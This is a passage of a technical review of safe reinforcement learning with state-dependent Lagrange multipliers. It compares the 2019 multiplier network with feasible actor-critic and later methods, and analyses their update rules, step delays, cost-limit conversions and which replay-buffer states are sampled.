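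Bohez and colleagues also trained policies with an adjustable floor. The policy and the critic both receive a target $z$, such as a walking speed, which sets the floor $\bar V_r(z)$, and the multiplier becomes $\lambda(s,z)$. Training draws targets at random from a range. The user can then run a single trained policy at different speeds, whereas a fixed floor would require training a new policy for each speed.

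### From cart-pole to a real arm

The first tests used three simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which were swinging up a pole on a moving cart, making a humanoid stand, and making it walk. The reward per step ranged from 0 to 1, the floor corresponded to 0.9 per step, and the cost was the size of the control force. Bohez and colleagues compared their method with training on task reward alone and with training on the suite's original reward, which includes a fixed bonus for low effort. Each cell below gives the average reward, then the average control cost, over whole episodes.

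| Task | Task reward alone | Original reward | Learned multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0.885; 1.92 | 0.895; 0.73 | 0.891; 0.30 |
| Humanoid standing | 0.964; 37.2 | 0.952; 27.5 | 0.961; 5.6 |
| Humanoid walking | 0.953; 26.8 | 0.957; 29.6 | 0.869; 21.6 |

The standing humanoid used 80 per cent less effort than with the original reward and performed the task just as well. The walking humanoid could save effort by slowing down, so its reward dropped towards the lower bound. Its reward averaged 0.869 over whole episodes and 0.903 over their second half, when the humanoid no longer had to find its balance.

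The real robot was a Sawyer arm with seven joints. It had to bring a 5 cm cube to a random point in a 20 cm workspace while keeping the cube visible to a camera despite several obstacles. Visibility was the constrained reward, with a required minimum of 95 per cent of the time, and the cost depended on distance from the target. (The paper gives this minimum as a value of 9.5, but with its stated discount factor of 0.99 it would be 95, unless the rewards were scaled.) The arm met the visibility requirement after about 200 training steps. Its reaching improved only after that and levelled off after about 2,500 steps, by which time the average weight had shifted to about 80 per cent on reaching and 20 per cent on visibility. The policy learned to follow the outline of the obstacles and to turn the wrist so that the cube faced the camera. The experiment is a good demonstration that the method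 runs on hardware, but no other method was tested on the arm, and the obstacles never moved during training.

The most detailed results come from a simulation of the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, on rough ground that changed every episode. The reward was forward speed, and the cost was motor power plus a penalty when the legs hit the body. For comparison, Bohez and colleagues trained policies with fixed penalty weights and gave them no extra reward for speed above the target, to reduce the incentive to exceed it. The table compares the learned multipliers with the fixed weight that came closest to the targets, 0.001. Each cell gives the average speed relative to the target, in m/s, and the average cost, in watts, over four training runs.

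| Target speed | Fixed weight | Learned multiplier, one target | Learned multiplier, target as input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | −0.01; 104 | +0.01; 127 | 0.00; 142 |
| 0.3 m/s | +0.06; 155 | +0.04; 90 | +0.02; 188 |
| 0.5 m/s | +0.13; 251 | +0.05; 143 | +0.05; 361 |

Tripling the fixed weight made the robot stand still at every target speed. Learning the multiplier avoided this kind of tuning, and it also used much less power at the two higher speeds in the table. However, a policy that took the target speed as an input used about two and a half times as much power at 0.5 m/s as one trained for that speed alone. Bohez and colleagues attribute this to the policy changing speed mainly by lengthening its stride, when different speeds call for different gaits. At 0.6 m/s, just outside the training range, the robot was 0.04 m/s below the target and its power use rose to 774 watts.

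These figures don't separate the benefit of a statewise multiplier from the benefit of learning a weight at all. Only one comparison does, on the Minitaur robot with a target speed of 0.5 m/s. With a single multiplier, the robot alternated during training between walking too slowly at low cost and too fast at high cost, although training eventually converged. With a multiplier for each state, the speed stayed closer to the target, the cost was slightly lower and the multipliers were generally smaller.

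This evidence is encouraging but limited. The learning curves cover one task and one target, and they show the average reward during training, not how many states fell below the floor. They therefore support a claim about steadier training more than one about statewise constraints. A different learning rate might also have steadied the single multiplier. Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a multiplier network makes oscillations worse, and they report severe oscillations with feasible actor-critic. The earlier algorithm's bounded values and capped multipliers may explain part of the difference.

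### What feasible actor-critic added

Ma and colleagues introduced feasible actor-critic in 2021 as "the first model-free constrained RL method that considers statewise safety", where model-free means that the agent learns without a model of its environment. They say that existing methods had not considered statewise constraints because nobody can sum over infinitely many states. Bohez and colleagues at DeepMind, whom they do not cite, had already got around this obstacle with a network. At least some researchers knew of that work. Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues, who were also at DeepMind, listed it among methods for constrained reinforcement learning in *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (2020).

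The claim is true only if read narrowly. Ma and colleagues define statewise safety as safety from each initial state, while Bohez and colleagues constrained task performance in each visited state. The word "statewise" was also already in use. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (Satija, Amortila and Pineau, 2020) had built constraints for individual states to enforce a limit on the total expected cost. The multiplier network, trained with an actor and two kinds of critic on replay-buffer batches, dates from 2019.

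Ma and colleagues' additions mostly concern safety. They replaced the lower bound on reward with a limit on the cost value and tested it on speed limits and obstacle avoidance. They also introduced the feasible region and required safety only from feasible starting states, so the set of constraints is fixed. In the earlier formulation, the set depends on the policy, so a policy can avoid a constraint by never visiting the state it applies to.

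Ma and colleagues' treatment of infeasible states is probably the most original part of their work. Bohez and colleagues had noticed that some states, such as those of a pendulum still swinging up, cannot meet a fixed floor. They suggested a floor that varies with the state, but a designer would then have to know in advance what is achievable in each state. Ma and colleagues instead use the growing multiplier to detect infeasible states. The 2019 algorithm would also raise the multiplier to its cap in those states, but its designers did not use this to detect them.

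Ma and colleagues made a smaller addition by proving that their sampled objective solves the same problem as the original sum over constraints. Bohez and colleagues had written down the sampled objective directly. The inner minimum in their 2019 objective leads to a similar conclusion almost immediately, although they did not state it.

Later papers have mostly credited the 2021 work. In *SafeRL-Kit*, Zhang and colleagues call statewise constraints a new concept introduced by Ma and colleagues, and *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) attributes "neural multipliers" to its authors' earlier work. The 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues describes its method as the first, to their knowledge, to stabilise the training of multiplier networks. It does not cite Bohez and colleagues either, although their Minitaur experiment seven years earlier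 had shown a multiplier network training more steadily than a single multiplier.

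## How does feasible actor-critic update its networks?

Feasible actor-critic is soft actor-critic (SAC) with two more networks to train, a cost critic and a multiplier network. Plain SAC already has five networks by the count in *SACn* (2025), a paper on a later variant: the policy, two reward critics and their target copies. Ma and colleagues add the cost critic with its own target copy, and the multiplier network, which has none. (They also keep a target copy of the policy, although none of their loss functions uses it.) Training repeats five operations:

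1. The agent acts with its current policy and stores each transition $(s, a, r, c, s')$ in the replay buffer.
2. On every gradient step, the algorithm draws 256 transitions from the buffer and updates all three critics.
3. On every $m_\pi$-th gradient step, it also updates the policy and the entropy temperature.
4. On every $m_\lambda$-th gradient step, it also updates the multiplier network.
5. At the end of every gradient step, it moves the target copies slightly towards the networks they copy.

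### Two critics for reward and one for cost

Let $s'$ be the next state in a stored transition and $a'$ an action that the current policy picks there. A bar marks a target copy. Both reward critics move towards the same target,

$$y = r + \gamma\Big(\min_{i=1,2}\bar Q_i(s',a') - \alpha\log\pi(a'|s')\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the temperature and the term with the logarithm is the entropy bonus. The loss and its gradient for one transition are

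$$J(\phi_i) = \tfrac12\big(Q_i(s,a)-y\big)^2, \qquad \nabla J(\phi_i) = \big(Q_i(s,a)-y\big)\,\nabla Q_i(s,a).$$

Here $\phi_i$ stands for the weights of critic $i$, and the gradient treats $y$ as a constant. Ma and colleagues take this part unchanged from Haarnoja and colleagues. The cost critic works the same way but has no entropy bonus, since its output has to be comparable with the cost limit:

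$$y_C = c + \gamma\,\bar Q_C(s',a'), \qquad \nabla J(\phi_C) = \big(Q_C(s,a)-y_C\big)\,\nabla Q_C(s,a).$$

The cost critic's target must use the next state and action. Ma and colleagues write the loss correctly, but the gradient printed below it uses the current state and action in the target instead. Suppose a step has no cost of its own but leads to a state with a cost value of 12, and the critic's current estimate for the step is 9. The correct target is $0.99\times12 = 11.88$, so the estimate rises. The printed target is about $0.99\times9 = 8.91$, so the estimate falls, and repeated updates take it to zero. With the printed gradient, the estimate settles at $c/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for a dangerous step and 0 for any other, whatever happens afterwards. A car heading for an obstacle would have a cost value of zero until it hit. The printed gradient is almost certainly a misprint, since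 a critic trained with it could not be used to predict danger.

The policy drifts towards actions whose cost the critic underestimates, just as it drifts towards actions whose reward is overestimated. SAC uses two reward critics, but feasible actor-critic uses only one cost critic, which offers no protection against underestimated costs. In their 2026 paper on multiplier networks, Zhang and colleagues train two cost critics and use the larger estimate.

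### The policy and the temperature

The policy loss is the statewise Lagrangian with critics in place of exact values, plus the entropy term:

$$J_\pi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B},\,a\sim\pi}\Big[\alpha\log\pi(a|s) - Q(s,a) + \lambda(s)\,\big(Q_C(s,a)-d\big)\Big].$$

The states come from the replay buffer $\mathcal{B}$, which changes what the constraint covers, but the actions are new ones from the current policy.

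To differentiate this loss, the algorithm separates the randomness in an action from the policy's weights $\theta$. The policy network outputs the centre and spread of a normal distribution. The algorithm draws a random number $\epsilon$, shifts and scales it by those outputs, and squashes the result into the allowed range with a tanh function. The action is then $a = f_\theta(\epsilon; s)$, a smooth function of the weights, and the gradient for one sample is

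$$\nabla_\theta J_\pi = \nabla_\theta\,\alpha\log\pi(a|s) + \Big(\nabla_a\,\alpha\log\pi(a|s) - \nabla_a Q(s,a) + \lambda(s)\,\nabla_a Q_C(s,a)\Big)\nabla_\theta f_\theta(\epsilon;s).$$

The limit $d$ has dropped out because it doesn't depend on the policy. It affects behaviour only through the multiplier, which weights cost against reward. If a slightly faster action would add 3 to the reward value and 1 to the cost value, the policy moves towards it when $\lambda(s)=2$ and away from it when $\lambda(s)=5$, leaving entropy aside. At a given $\lambda(s)$, the direction is the same whether the state's cost value is far below or far above the limit.

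The temperature update follows the policy update. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the loss as

$$J(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B},\,a\sim\pi}\big[-\alpha\,(\log\pi(a|s) + \bar{\mathcal{H}})\big],$$

where $\bar{\mathcal{H}}$ is a target entropy. Gradient descent on this loss raises $\alpha$ when the actions are less random than the target and lowers it when they are more random. Ma and colleagues set the target to minus the number of action dimensions. A negative entropy is normal for continuous actions: a uniform distribution of width $w$ has entropy $\ln w$, so a target of $-1$ per dimension corresponds to a width of about 0.37 in a range from $-1$ to 1. Feasible actor-critic therefore runs two kinds of dual ascent side by side, one on a single number for average entropy and one on a network for cost.

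### The multiplier network

The multiplier network has weights $\xi$. Its objective is the only part of the policy loss that depends on them:

$$J_\lambda(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B},\,a\sim\pi}\big[\lambda_\xi(s)\,(Q_C(s,a)-d)\big].$$

The policy step lowers the Lagrangian, but this step raises it, so the algorithm adds the gradient instead of subtracting it:

$$\xi \leftarrow \xi + \beta_\lambda\,\big(Q_C(s,a)-d\big)\,\nabla_\xi\lambda_\xi(s),$$

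with learning rate $\beta_\lambda$. Because the action comes from the current policy, $Q_C(s,a)$ averages out to the cost value $v_C(s)$ of that policy, provided the critic is accurate. A single action gives a noisy estimate of it. Zhang and colleagues average over five actions in their 2026 algorithm.

This update resembles dual ascent on each state's multiplier, but it differs because the states share weights. Suppose a network has two weights, $u$ and $w$, and its multiplier is $u$ in state A and $u+w$ in state B. B is 10 over its limit, the learning rate is 0.05, and the batch contains only B. Exact dual ascent would raise B's multiplier by 0.5 and leave A's unchanged. The gradient step raises both weights by 0.5, so B's multiplier rises by 1 and A's by 0.5. Zhang and colleagues note more generally that a gradient step on the weights distorts the dual ascent step in each state. Batches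 that contain A will usually correct some of the error, because A is under its limit and its gradient lowers its multiplier.

After these updates, each target copy moves a fraction $\tau = 0.005$ of the way towards its network:

$$\bar\phi \leftarrow \tau\phi + (1-\tau)\bar\phi.$$

At this rate, a target copy needs about 139 gradient steps to close half the gap between it and the network it tracks. The copies update on every gradient step, including those that leave the multiplier unchanged. *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* lists the order of updates most clearly. It describes safe set actor-critic, a nearly identical algorithm from the same group that uses a different cost signal.

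### Keeping the multiplier from going negative

A multiplier for a "no more than" constraint must never fall below zero, but the gradient step doesn't enforce this. In a safe state the excess is negative on every update, so the step keeps pushing the multiplier down.

A negative multiplier would reward the policy for incurring cost. In start A of the earlier example, the policy chooses a cost of $4-\lambda$, which is within the limit of 10 without any penalty. Without a floor at zero, dual ascent would lower $\lambda$ to $-6$ and raise the cost from 4 to the limit.

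How the original algorithm avoids this is unclear. Ma and colleagues list a linear output layer in their settings, which allows any value, and don't mention a floor. They do report multipliers of zero in safe parts of an episode. An unrestricted linear output would be unlikely to settle there, so their code probably clips the output or applies some further function to it. Their single-multiplier baselines seem to use the softplus function, since the listed starting value is softplus(0). (They give this as 0.268, but softplus(0) is about 0.69.)

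In the autonomous-driving toolkit SafeRL-Kit, Zhang and colleagues state their choice openly. Their version of feasible actor-critic passes the network's output $x$ through softplus,

$$\lambda = \ln(1+e^x),$$

which is always positive and close to $x$ when $x$ is large. It can't reach zero, so even the safest state keeps a small penalty on cost, which does little harm. A more serious weakness is that the function is nearly flat where the multiplier is small. Its slope is $1-e^{-\lambda}$, so at $\lambda = 0.01$ the slope is also about 0.01, and the gradient for that state shrinks by a factor of 100. If the policy later becomes dangerous there, the multiplier is slow to recover, although the optimiser's rescaling of gradients and updates from similar states can speed it up.

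For a single multiplier, the toolkit replaces a negative value with zero after each step. This is harder with a network because the step changes the weights, not the multiplier itself. Clipping the network's output at zero would remove the gradient wherever the unclipped output is negative, so a state in that range could get a penalty again only through updates from other states. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues instead clipped the target values at zero and fitted the network to them.

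### Dual ascent when the policy responds late

In start B of the earlier example, the multiplier climbed smoothly to 10 because the policy moved to its best cost, $20-\lambda$, before every update and the cost values were exact. In practice, the policy and the cost critic both lag behind. The left half of the table continues the run from start B, with the same step size of 0.5. The right half shows the simplest lag, where each update uses the cost of a policy still adapted to the previous multiplier.

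| Updates so far | λ, immediate response | Cost used next | λ, response one update late | Cost used next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 11.25 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 4 | 9.38 | 10.63 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 9.69 | 10.31 | 11.25 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 9.84 | 10.16 | 10 | 8.75 |
| 7 | 9.92 | 10.08 | 9.38 | 10 |

With the lag, the multiplier reaches the correct value of 10 after two updates, then overshoots because the next update still uses a cost of 15. The policy becomes too cautious, with a cost of 7.5, and the multiplier later falls below 10. These swings die out. If the response is two updates late, the multiplier climbs to 17.5 and the cost drops to 2.5 before both settle. If it is three updates late, with the same step size, they never settle.

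With a smaller step of 0.25 and a lag of one update, the multiplier passes through 2.5, 5, 6.88, 8.13 and 8.91 without overshooting. But a smaller step also leaves the policy above its limit for longer, both at the start and whenever the policy later becomes dangerous.

The cost critic also takes time to reflect a change in the policy. Its estimates change first for states close to the danger, then for earlier states as the target copy catches up. Ma and colleagues split the work among parallel processes that collect data, store it and compute gradients asynchronously, so some gradients may come from slightly outdated weights.

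### Delays and learning rates

Ma and colleagues report that plain alternating updates converged poorly, so they update the policy less often than the critics, and the multiplier less often than the policy. They took the idea from TD3's delayed policy updates and from the training of generative adversarial networks, where one network minimizes an objective that the other maximizes. Their experiments used two sets of delays, one for simulated walking robots with a speed limit and one for Safety Gym, where an agent has to reach targets while avoiding obstacles. The next table compares these settings with those in the SafeRL-Kit version, which builds on TD3. Arrows show learning rates that fall linearly during training.

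| | Speed limits | Safety Gym | SafeRL-Kit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy update every | 2 steps | 4 steps | 2 steps |
| Multiplier update every | 6 steps | 12 steps | 12 steps |
| Critic learning rate | 8e-5 → 1e-6 | 8e-5 → 1e-6 | 3e-4 |
| Policy learning rate | 3e-5 → 1e-6 | 3e-5 → 1e-6 | 3e-4 |
| Multiplier learning rate | 5e-5 → 5e-6 | 5e-5 → 5e-6 | 1e-5 |

Ma and colleagues don't explain why the delays are twice as long in Safety Gym, though they call the speed limit the easier constraint. A plausible reason for the longer delays is that Safety Gym's cost is 0 on most steps and 1 on dangerous ones, so the cost critic needs more updates to become useful. In both settings, the policy gets three updates for each multiplier update.

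In *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy*, the delays have a theoretical purpose. The convergence proof for safe set actor-critic assumes that the multiplier's learning rate is much smaller than the policy's, and its authors present the delays as a practical way to meet that assumption. (The formula they print has the two rates the wrong way round.)

The original algorithm's settings do not come close to meeting this requirement. The multiplier's learning rate is higher than the policy's, by a factor of 1.7 at the start of training and 5 at the end. Because the multiplier is updated once for every three policy updates, it starts at about 56 per cent of the policy's speed. If both rates fall over the whole run, it overtakes the policy in roughly the last 5 per cent of training. In the SafeRL-Kit version, the multiplier learns at about 0.6 per cent of the policy's speed throughout, about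 a hundredth of the original's relative speed at the start. The comparison is rough, because an equal change in weights can have very different effects in two networks, but the gap is large enough that experiments with the two versions test quite different training regimes.

The delays are also too short for the cost critic to catch up. With $\tau = 0.005$, the target copy closes only 3 per cent of a gap in 6 gradient steps and 6 per cent in 12. The delays mainly slow the multiplier down. In their 2026 algorithm, Zhang and colleagues wait 200 gradient steps between rounds of multiplier updates, because they argue that the policy should be close to convergence first. With the same $\tau$, a target copy would close about 63 per cent of a gap in that time.

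The reward scale also affects how much the multiplier has to change. Ma and colleagues multiply rewards by 0.2 in the speed tasks but leave them unscaled in Safety Gym. A multiplier measures reward given up per unit of cost avoided, so scaling rewards by 0.2 scales the ideal multiplier by the same factor, apart from the effect of the entropy bonus. A learning rate that suits one reward scale may therefore be too high or too low for another.

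Feasible actor-critic also delays training its multiplier network. The paper says that this training starts "until" the cost value gets close to the limit, which presumably means that it starts only then. The paper gives oscillation as the reason and presents the delay as an alternative to the PID method of Stooke and colleagues.

Delaying the multiplier updates probably helps because a new cost critic outputs values near zero. With a limit of 10, every state then seems to be about 10 under its limit, and the first updates would push all the multipliers down based on meaningless estimates. With softplus, the multipliers could end up on the flat part of the function just before the algorithm needed them. Waiting also makes the first multiplier updates small, since the estimated cost is close to the limit when they begin. Until then, the policy trains with whatever the untrained multiplier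 network outputs, so it may act dangerously, which is acceptable only in simulation. Ma and colleagues don't say how close to the limit the estimates must be or over which states they measure this, and their algorithm listing omits the condition.

The paper reports that these tricks improved stability significantly, but its conclusion still lists oscillation and sensitivity to the multiplier update as unsolved problems.

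### Turning a rate of danger into a cost limit

Designers usually think of safety as a rate, such as "at most 10 per cent of actions may be dangerous", but the algorithm needs a limit on a discounted sum. Let $\rho$ be the highest acceptable rate and $N$ the number of steps in an episode. If every step adds the same expected cost $\rho$, the discounted total from the start is

$$d = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\rho = \rho\,\frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma}.$$

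In Safety Gym, $N = 1000$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, so $\gamma^N$ is about 0.00004, and Ma and colleagues drop it. A 10 per cent rate then gives their limit, $d = 0.1/(1-0.99) = 10$.

The conversion assumes that dangerous steps occur uniformly through the episode. Ma and colleagues mention this assumption only briefly, but it deserves more attention. The episodes below all last 1,000 steps.

| Dangerous steps | Share of the episode | Discounted cost from the start |
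|---|---|---|
| 100, evenly spread | 10% | about 10 |
| The first 100 | 10% | 63.4 |
| The last 100 | 10% | 0.007 |
| The first 11 | 1.1% | 10.5 |
| The last 500 | 50% | 0.65 |

An agent that crosses a hazard in its first 11 steps and then stays safe breaks the limit with a danger rate of 1.1 per cent, but an agent that is in danger for the whole second half of the episode meets it easily. Danger can easily be this uneven in real tasks, for instance when obstacles cluster around the target the agent has to reach.

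The limit is therefore closer to a cap on danger over roughly the next hundred steps than to a cap on the rate over a whole episode. SafeRL-Kit uses a limit of 0.1, which the same formula converts to one dangerous step in a thousand. From any given state, one dangerous step that is certain to happen breaks that limit only if it comes within the next 229 steps. The agent that is in danger for the second half of its episode would break either limit if the constraint also applied to states in the middle of the episode, so the choice of states for the updates matters a great deal.

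## Which states are sampled, and what does that enforce?

The equivalence theorem behind feasible actor-critic averages over start states drawn from $d_0$. The algorithm instead draws states from the replay buffer for both the policy and multiplier updates. Ma and colleagues introduce the buffer-based policy loss with "According to Theorem 7" but don't explain the switch. With 1,000-step episodes, only one in a thousand stored states is a start state, so about three in four batches of 256 contain none. In practice, the limit applies to states that the agent visited during training.

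Most later methods have the same mismatch. The table includes SAC-ALaM (2026), which fits its multiplier network to target values, and reachability-constrained learning, which limits the worst violation along a trajectory instead of a discounted total.

| Method | States that the stated limit covers | States used in the updates |
|---|---|---|
| Bohez and colleagues | Every state the policy visits | Replay buffer |
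| Feasible actor-critic | Feasible starts | Replay buffer of 500,000 |
| Safe set actor-critic | All possible starts, each weighted by its start probability | Replay buffer of 500,000 |
| Reachability-constrained learning | Feasible starts | Replay buffer of 50,000, or the current policy's episodes in the on-policy version |
| Feasible actor-critic in SafeRL-Kit | Feasible starts | Replay buffer |
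| SAC-ALaM | Every start with positive probability | Replay buffer of 2,000,000 |

Only the 2019 method has a stated limit that roughly matches the states it samples, though its buffer also holds states from older policies. An appendix to *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* lists several gaps between the paper's assumptions and its practice, such as continuous states and finite learning schedules, but omits the mismatch between the stated limit and the sampled states.

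Safe set actor-critic involves three different state distributions. The Lagrangian in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* weights each state's constraint by the probability of starting in that state, and the paper says explicitly that states outside the initial set have no constraint. The algorithm trains on states from the buffer, almost all of which are outside the initial set. The convergence proof uses the discounted distribution of states that the current policy visits, with the justification that this policy collected the buffer. That would be true only if the algorithm emptied the buffer after every policy update.

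In this case the code comes closer to what safety requires than the stated problem does. The algorithm constrains how a measure of danger changes over a single step. The paper's safety argument needs this constraint to hold at every step of an episode, and imposing it only at the start would not restrict later steps.

### A limit at the start leaves later states free

The cost value of a start includes the cost values of later states, but discounts them. For any number of steps $T$,

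$$v_C(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t c_t + \gamma^T v_C(s_T)\Big].$$

Suppose an agent drives for 100 steps without any cost and arrives at a state with a cost value of 20. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the cost value at the start is $0.99^{100}\times 20$, or about 7.3. The start is therefore safe under a limit of 10, even though the agent will reach a state with twice that cost value.

A start-state limit of $d$ allows a cost value of up to $d/\gamma^T$ after $T$ cost-free steps. With $d = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that is about 27 after 100 steps. After 230 steps it exceeds 100, the highest possible cost value when the per-step cost is at most 1, so the limit no longer restricts anything.

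The uneven episodes used earlier to test the conversion from danger rates to cost limits show how much the choice of states matters. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and a state's cost value counts the costs from that state to the end of the episode.

| Dangerous steps | Cost value at the start | Average over all steps | Highest at any step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, evenly spread | about 10 | 9 | about 10 |
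| The first 100 | 63.4 | 3.7 | 63.4 |
| The last 100 | 0.007 | 10 | 63.4 |
| The last 500 | 0.65 | 50 | 99.3 |

A limit of 10 on the start state permits the two episodes that end badly, but a limit on every visited state rules out both of them and the episode that begins badly.

A single multiplier that learns from replay data controls the average cost value over all steps. In SafeRL-Kit, Zhang and colleagues also state the single-multiplier problem over start states, but they update the multiplier with the average excess over a buffer batch. The average cost value is close to 100 times the share of dangerous steps, unless the danger comes early, because each dangerous step adds a total of about $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$ to the cost values of itself and the steps before it. The formula $d = \rho/(1-\gamma)$ therefore works much better for an off-policy single multiplier than for a limit on start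 states. Because of this difference in sampling, off-policy and on-policy "single-multiplier baselines" may control different quantities.

Constraining visited states also reduces averaging over chance outcomes. Suppose traffic sends the agent from one start, with equal probability, to a clear road with a cost value of 0 or a crowded junction with a cost value of 20. The start's cost value of about 10 is within its limit, but the junction is constrained separately and its cost value exceeds its limit.

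If the limit is zero and costs are non-negative, enforcing the limit at start states also enforces it at every state the policy reaches from them, because a start state has a cost value of zero only if the policy never incurs a cost from there. The 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues uses this argument to turn a safety requirement at every time step into a condition on start states. Their experiments relax the limit to 0.1 to keep the policies from becoming too cautious, so a start state can meet the limit even if the policy later reaches states that exceed it.

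Something similar happens in reachability-constrained learning. In theory, the value of a state is the worst violation anywhere ahead, so a safe value at the start guarantees safe values later. But the algorithm trains a discounted version,

$$Q_h(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma\max\{h(s),\, Q_h(s',a')\},$$

where $h(s)$ is positive when the state breaks the constraint. If $h$ is $-1$ along a safe stretch and $+1$ from then on, the value $n$ steps before the danger is $-1 + 2\times 0.99^n$. This becomes negative at 69 steps, so a start further away than that looks safe although the policy is certain to break the constraint.

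The buffer contains some initial states, so a policy that met the limit in every stored state would also meet it in those. Training on the buffer is therefore stricter in principle than training only on initial states, which is probably an improvement for collisions. It also gives meaning to the multipliers at mid-episode states, which Ma and colleagues use to judge feasibility. The theorem covers those multipliers only at states where an episode can also start.

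The drawback is that the policy can visit infeasible states even when every episode starts in the feasible region, as in the original braking test. An untrained braking policy may start 50 metres from the obstacle at 10 m/s, brake too late, and fill the buffer with states from which no policy could stop in time.

### Separate multipliers make sampling a question of speed

Let $b(s)$ be the probability of drawing state $s$ from the buffer, and suppose for now that it is fixed. If each state has a separate multiplier, the average dual ascent step is

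$$\lambda(s) \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda(s) + \alpha\, b(s)\,(v_C(s)-d)\big).$$

The multiplier stops changing when the excess is zero, or when the excess is negative and the multiplier is already zero. As long as $b(s)$ is positive, its value doesn't affect either condition. The policy loss for each state is also multiplied by $b(s)$, which does not change the best action there if the policy can choose each state's action separately. Sampling a state more often then speeds up learning without changing the result. If $b(s)$ is zero, the multiplier never changes and no limit is enforced at that state.

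The multiplier of a rarely sampled state can converge much more slowly. In the running example, with a learning rate of 0.5 and a policy that responds immediately, the multiplier for start B takes 4 updates to get within 10 per cent of its final value if every sample is B, 45 if B makes up a tenth of the samples, and about 4,600 if B makes up a thousandth. A finite training run may therefore end with a rare state still unsafe, even though the sampling does not affect the eventual solution.

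That solution can still differ from the best policy that keeps every visited state within its limit, because the actor loss at each state uses only that state's multiplier. Suppose a start state S always incurs a cost of 5 and leads to a junction J, where the agent chooses a further cost and prefers 20. Both states have a limit of 10, ignoring discounting. The multiplier of J stops rising once the cost there is 10. S then has a cost value of 15, so its multiplier keeps growing, but no action taken in S can reduce the cost. S therefore appears infeasible, although it would be within its limit if the agent chose a cost of 5 at J.

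The exact gradient of the start-state Lagrangian would apply the multiplier of S to the action at J. The buffer-based loss does not, so it is not just a reweighted version of the same objective. With a neural network, the growing multiplier at S might also raise the multiplier at J because the two states share weights, but not necessarily by the right amount.

### What a limited multiplier function enforces

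No practical algorithm has a separate multiplier for each state. To see what sharing does, let the multiplier be a sum of fixed, non-negative functions of the state, called features, with non-negative weights:

$$\lambda(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\xi_i\,\phi_i(s), \qquad \xi_i \ge 0,\quad \phi_i(s)\ge 0.$$

Putting this into the penalty term and collecting everything that multiplies $\xi_i$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\big[\lambda(s)\,(v_C(s)-d)\big] = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\xi_i\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\big[\phi_i(s)\,(v_C(s)-d)\big].$$

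Dual ascent therefore raises $\xi_i$ when the expectation beside it is positive and lowers it when that expectation is negative. It can come to rest only if

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\big[\phi_i(s)\,(v_C(s)-d)\big] \le 0 \quad\text{for every } i,$$

with equality wherever $\xi_i$ is positive. Training enforces these $m$ weighted averages and nothing else, however many states there are. A feature that is 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere gives that state its own limit. A feature that is 1 throughout a region limits only the region's average. With one constant feature, the condition is $\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}[v_C(s)] \le d$, which is the single-multiplier method again.

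If A makes up 90 per cent of the samples in the two-state example, the sampled average cost without a penalty is $0.9\times4+0.1\times20 = 5.6$. A constant multiplier therefore stays at zero and the cost in B stays at 20, just as when B was a rare start.

Letting the multiplier vary with the state does not necessarily help. The next table uses a single feature that equals 1 in B and $k$ in A. The weighted excess is the expectation that determines whether the multiplier starts to rise from zero.

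| Feature in A, $k$ | Weighted excess at λ = 0 | Final λ in B | Final cost in A | Final cost in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.4 | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| 0.5 | −1.7 | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 15.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 10 |

With $k = 0.5$, the function never penalises B, although it could penalise B twice as heavily as A. The function's weight starts to rise only if $k$ is below about 0.19. Even at $k = 0.1$, the slack in A offsets more than half of the initial excess in B, and training stops with B still 5.8 over its limit. Averaging remains a problem whenever a dangerous state shares a feature with common, safe states.

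This exposes a gap in the convergence proof for safe set actor-critic. The proof supposes that a state still violates its constraint at the end of training, then computes the multiplier network's gradient from that state alone. This gradient is not zero, which contradicts the assumption that training has finished. But the actual gradient is an average over all states, and its terms can cancel, as they do in the row for $k = 0.1$. The proof for reachability-constrained learning has a related gap. It finds a balance point in the multiplier network's weights, then applies a theorem that requires a balance point in the multipliers themselves. Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem in theory by assuming that the network can represent any multiplier function exactly.

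Real multiplier networks are far more flexible than a single feature. At rest, a network satisfies one condition per weight,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\Big[\frac{\partial\lambda_\xi(s)}{\partial\xi_i}\,(v_C(s)-d)\Big] = 0,$$

where the derivative takes the place of the feature. Derivatives can be negative and change during training, so the simple result for fixed features is only a guide. A network with two hidden layers of 256 units, the size that Ma and colleagues use, has about 86,000 weights if the observation consists of 76 numbers, as in some Safety Gym tasks. That is many more conditions than a single multiplier imposes, but fewer than the 500,000 states in the buffer. Many of those states are nearly identical, so the network may not need a separate condition for each one. The open question is whether it can separate the dangerous states from their safe neighbours.

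### What the buffer contains

The distribution $b$ changes during training because it depends on how the agent has behaved so far. If an agent spends 10 steps near a hazard in one episode out of 50, and each episode lasts 1,000 steps, those states make up 0.02 per cent of the buffer. About one in 20 batches of 256 then includes one of them. Feasible actor-critic updates its multiplier every 12 gradient steps in Safety Gym, so such a state enters a multiplier update roughly once in 230 gradient steps.

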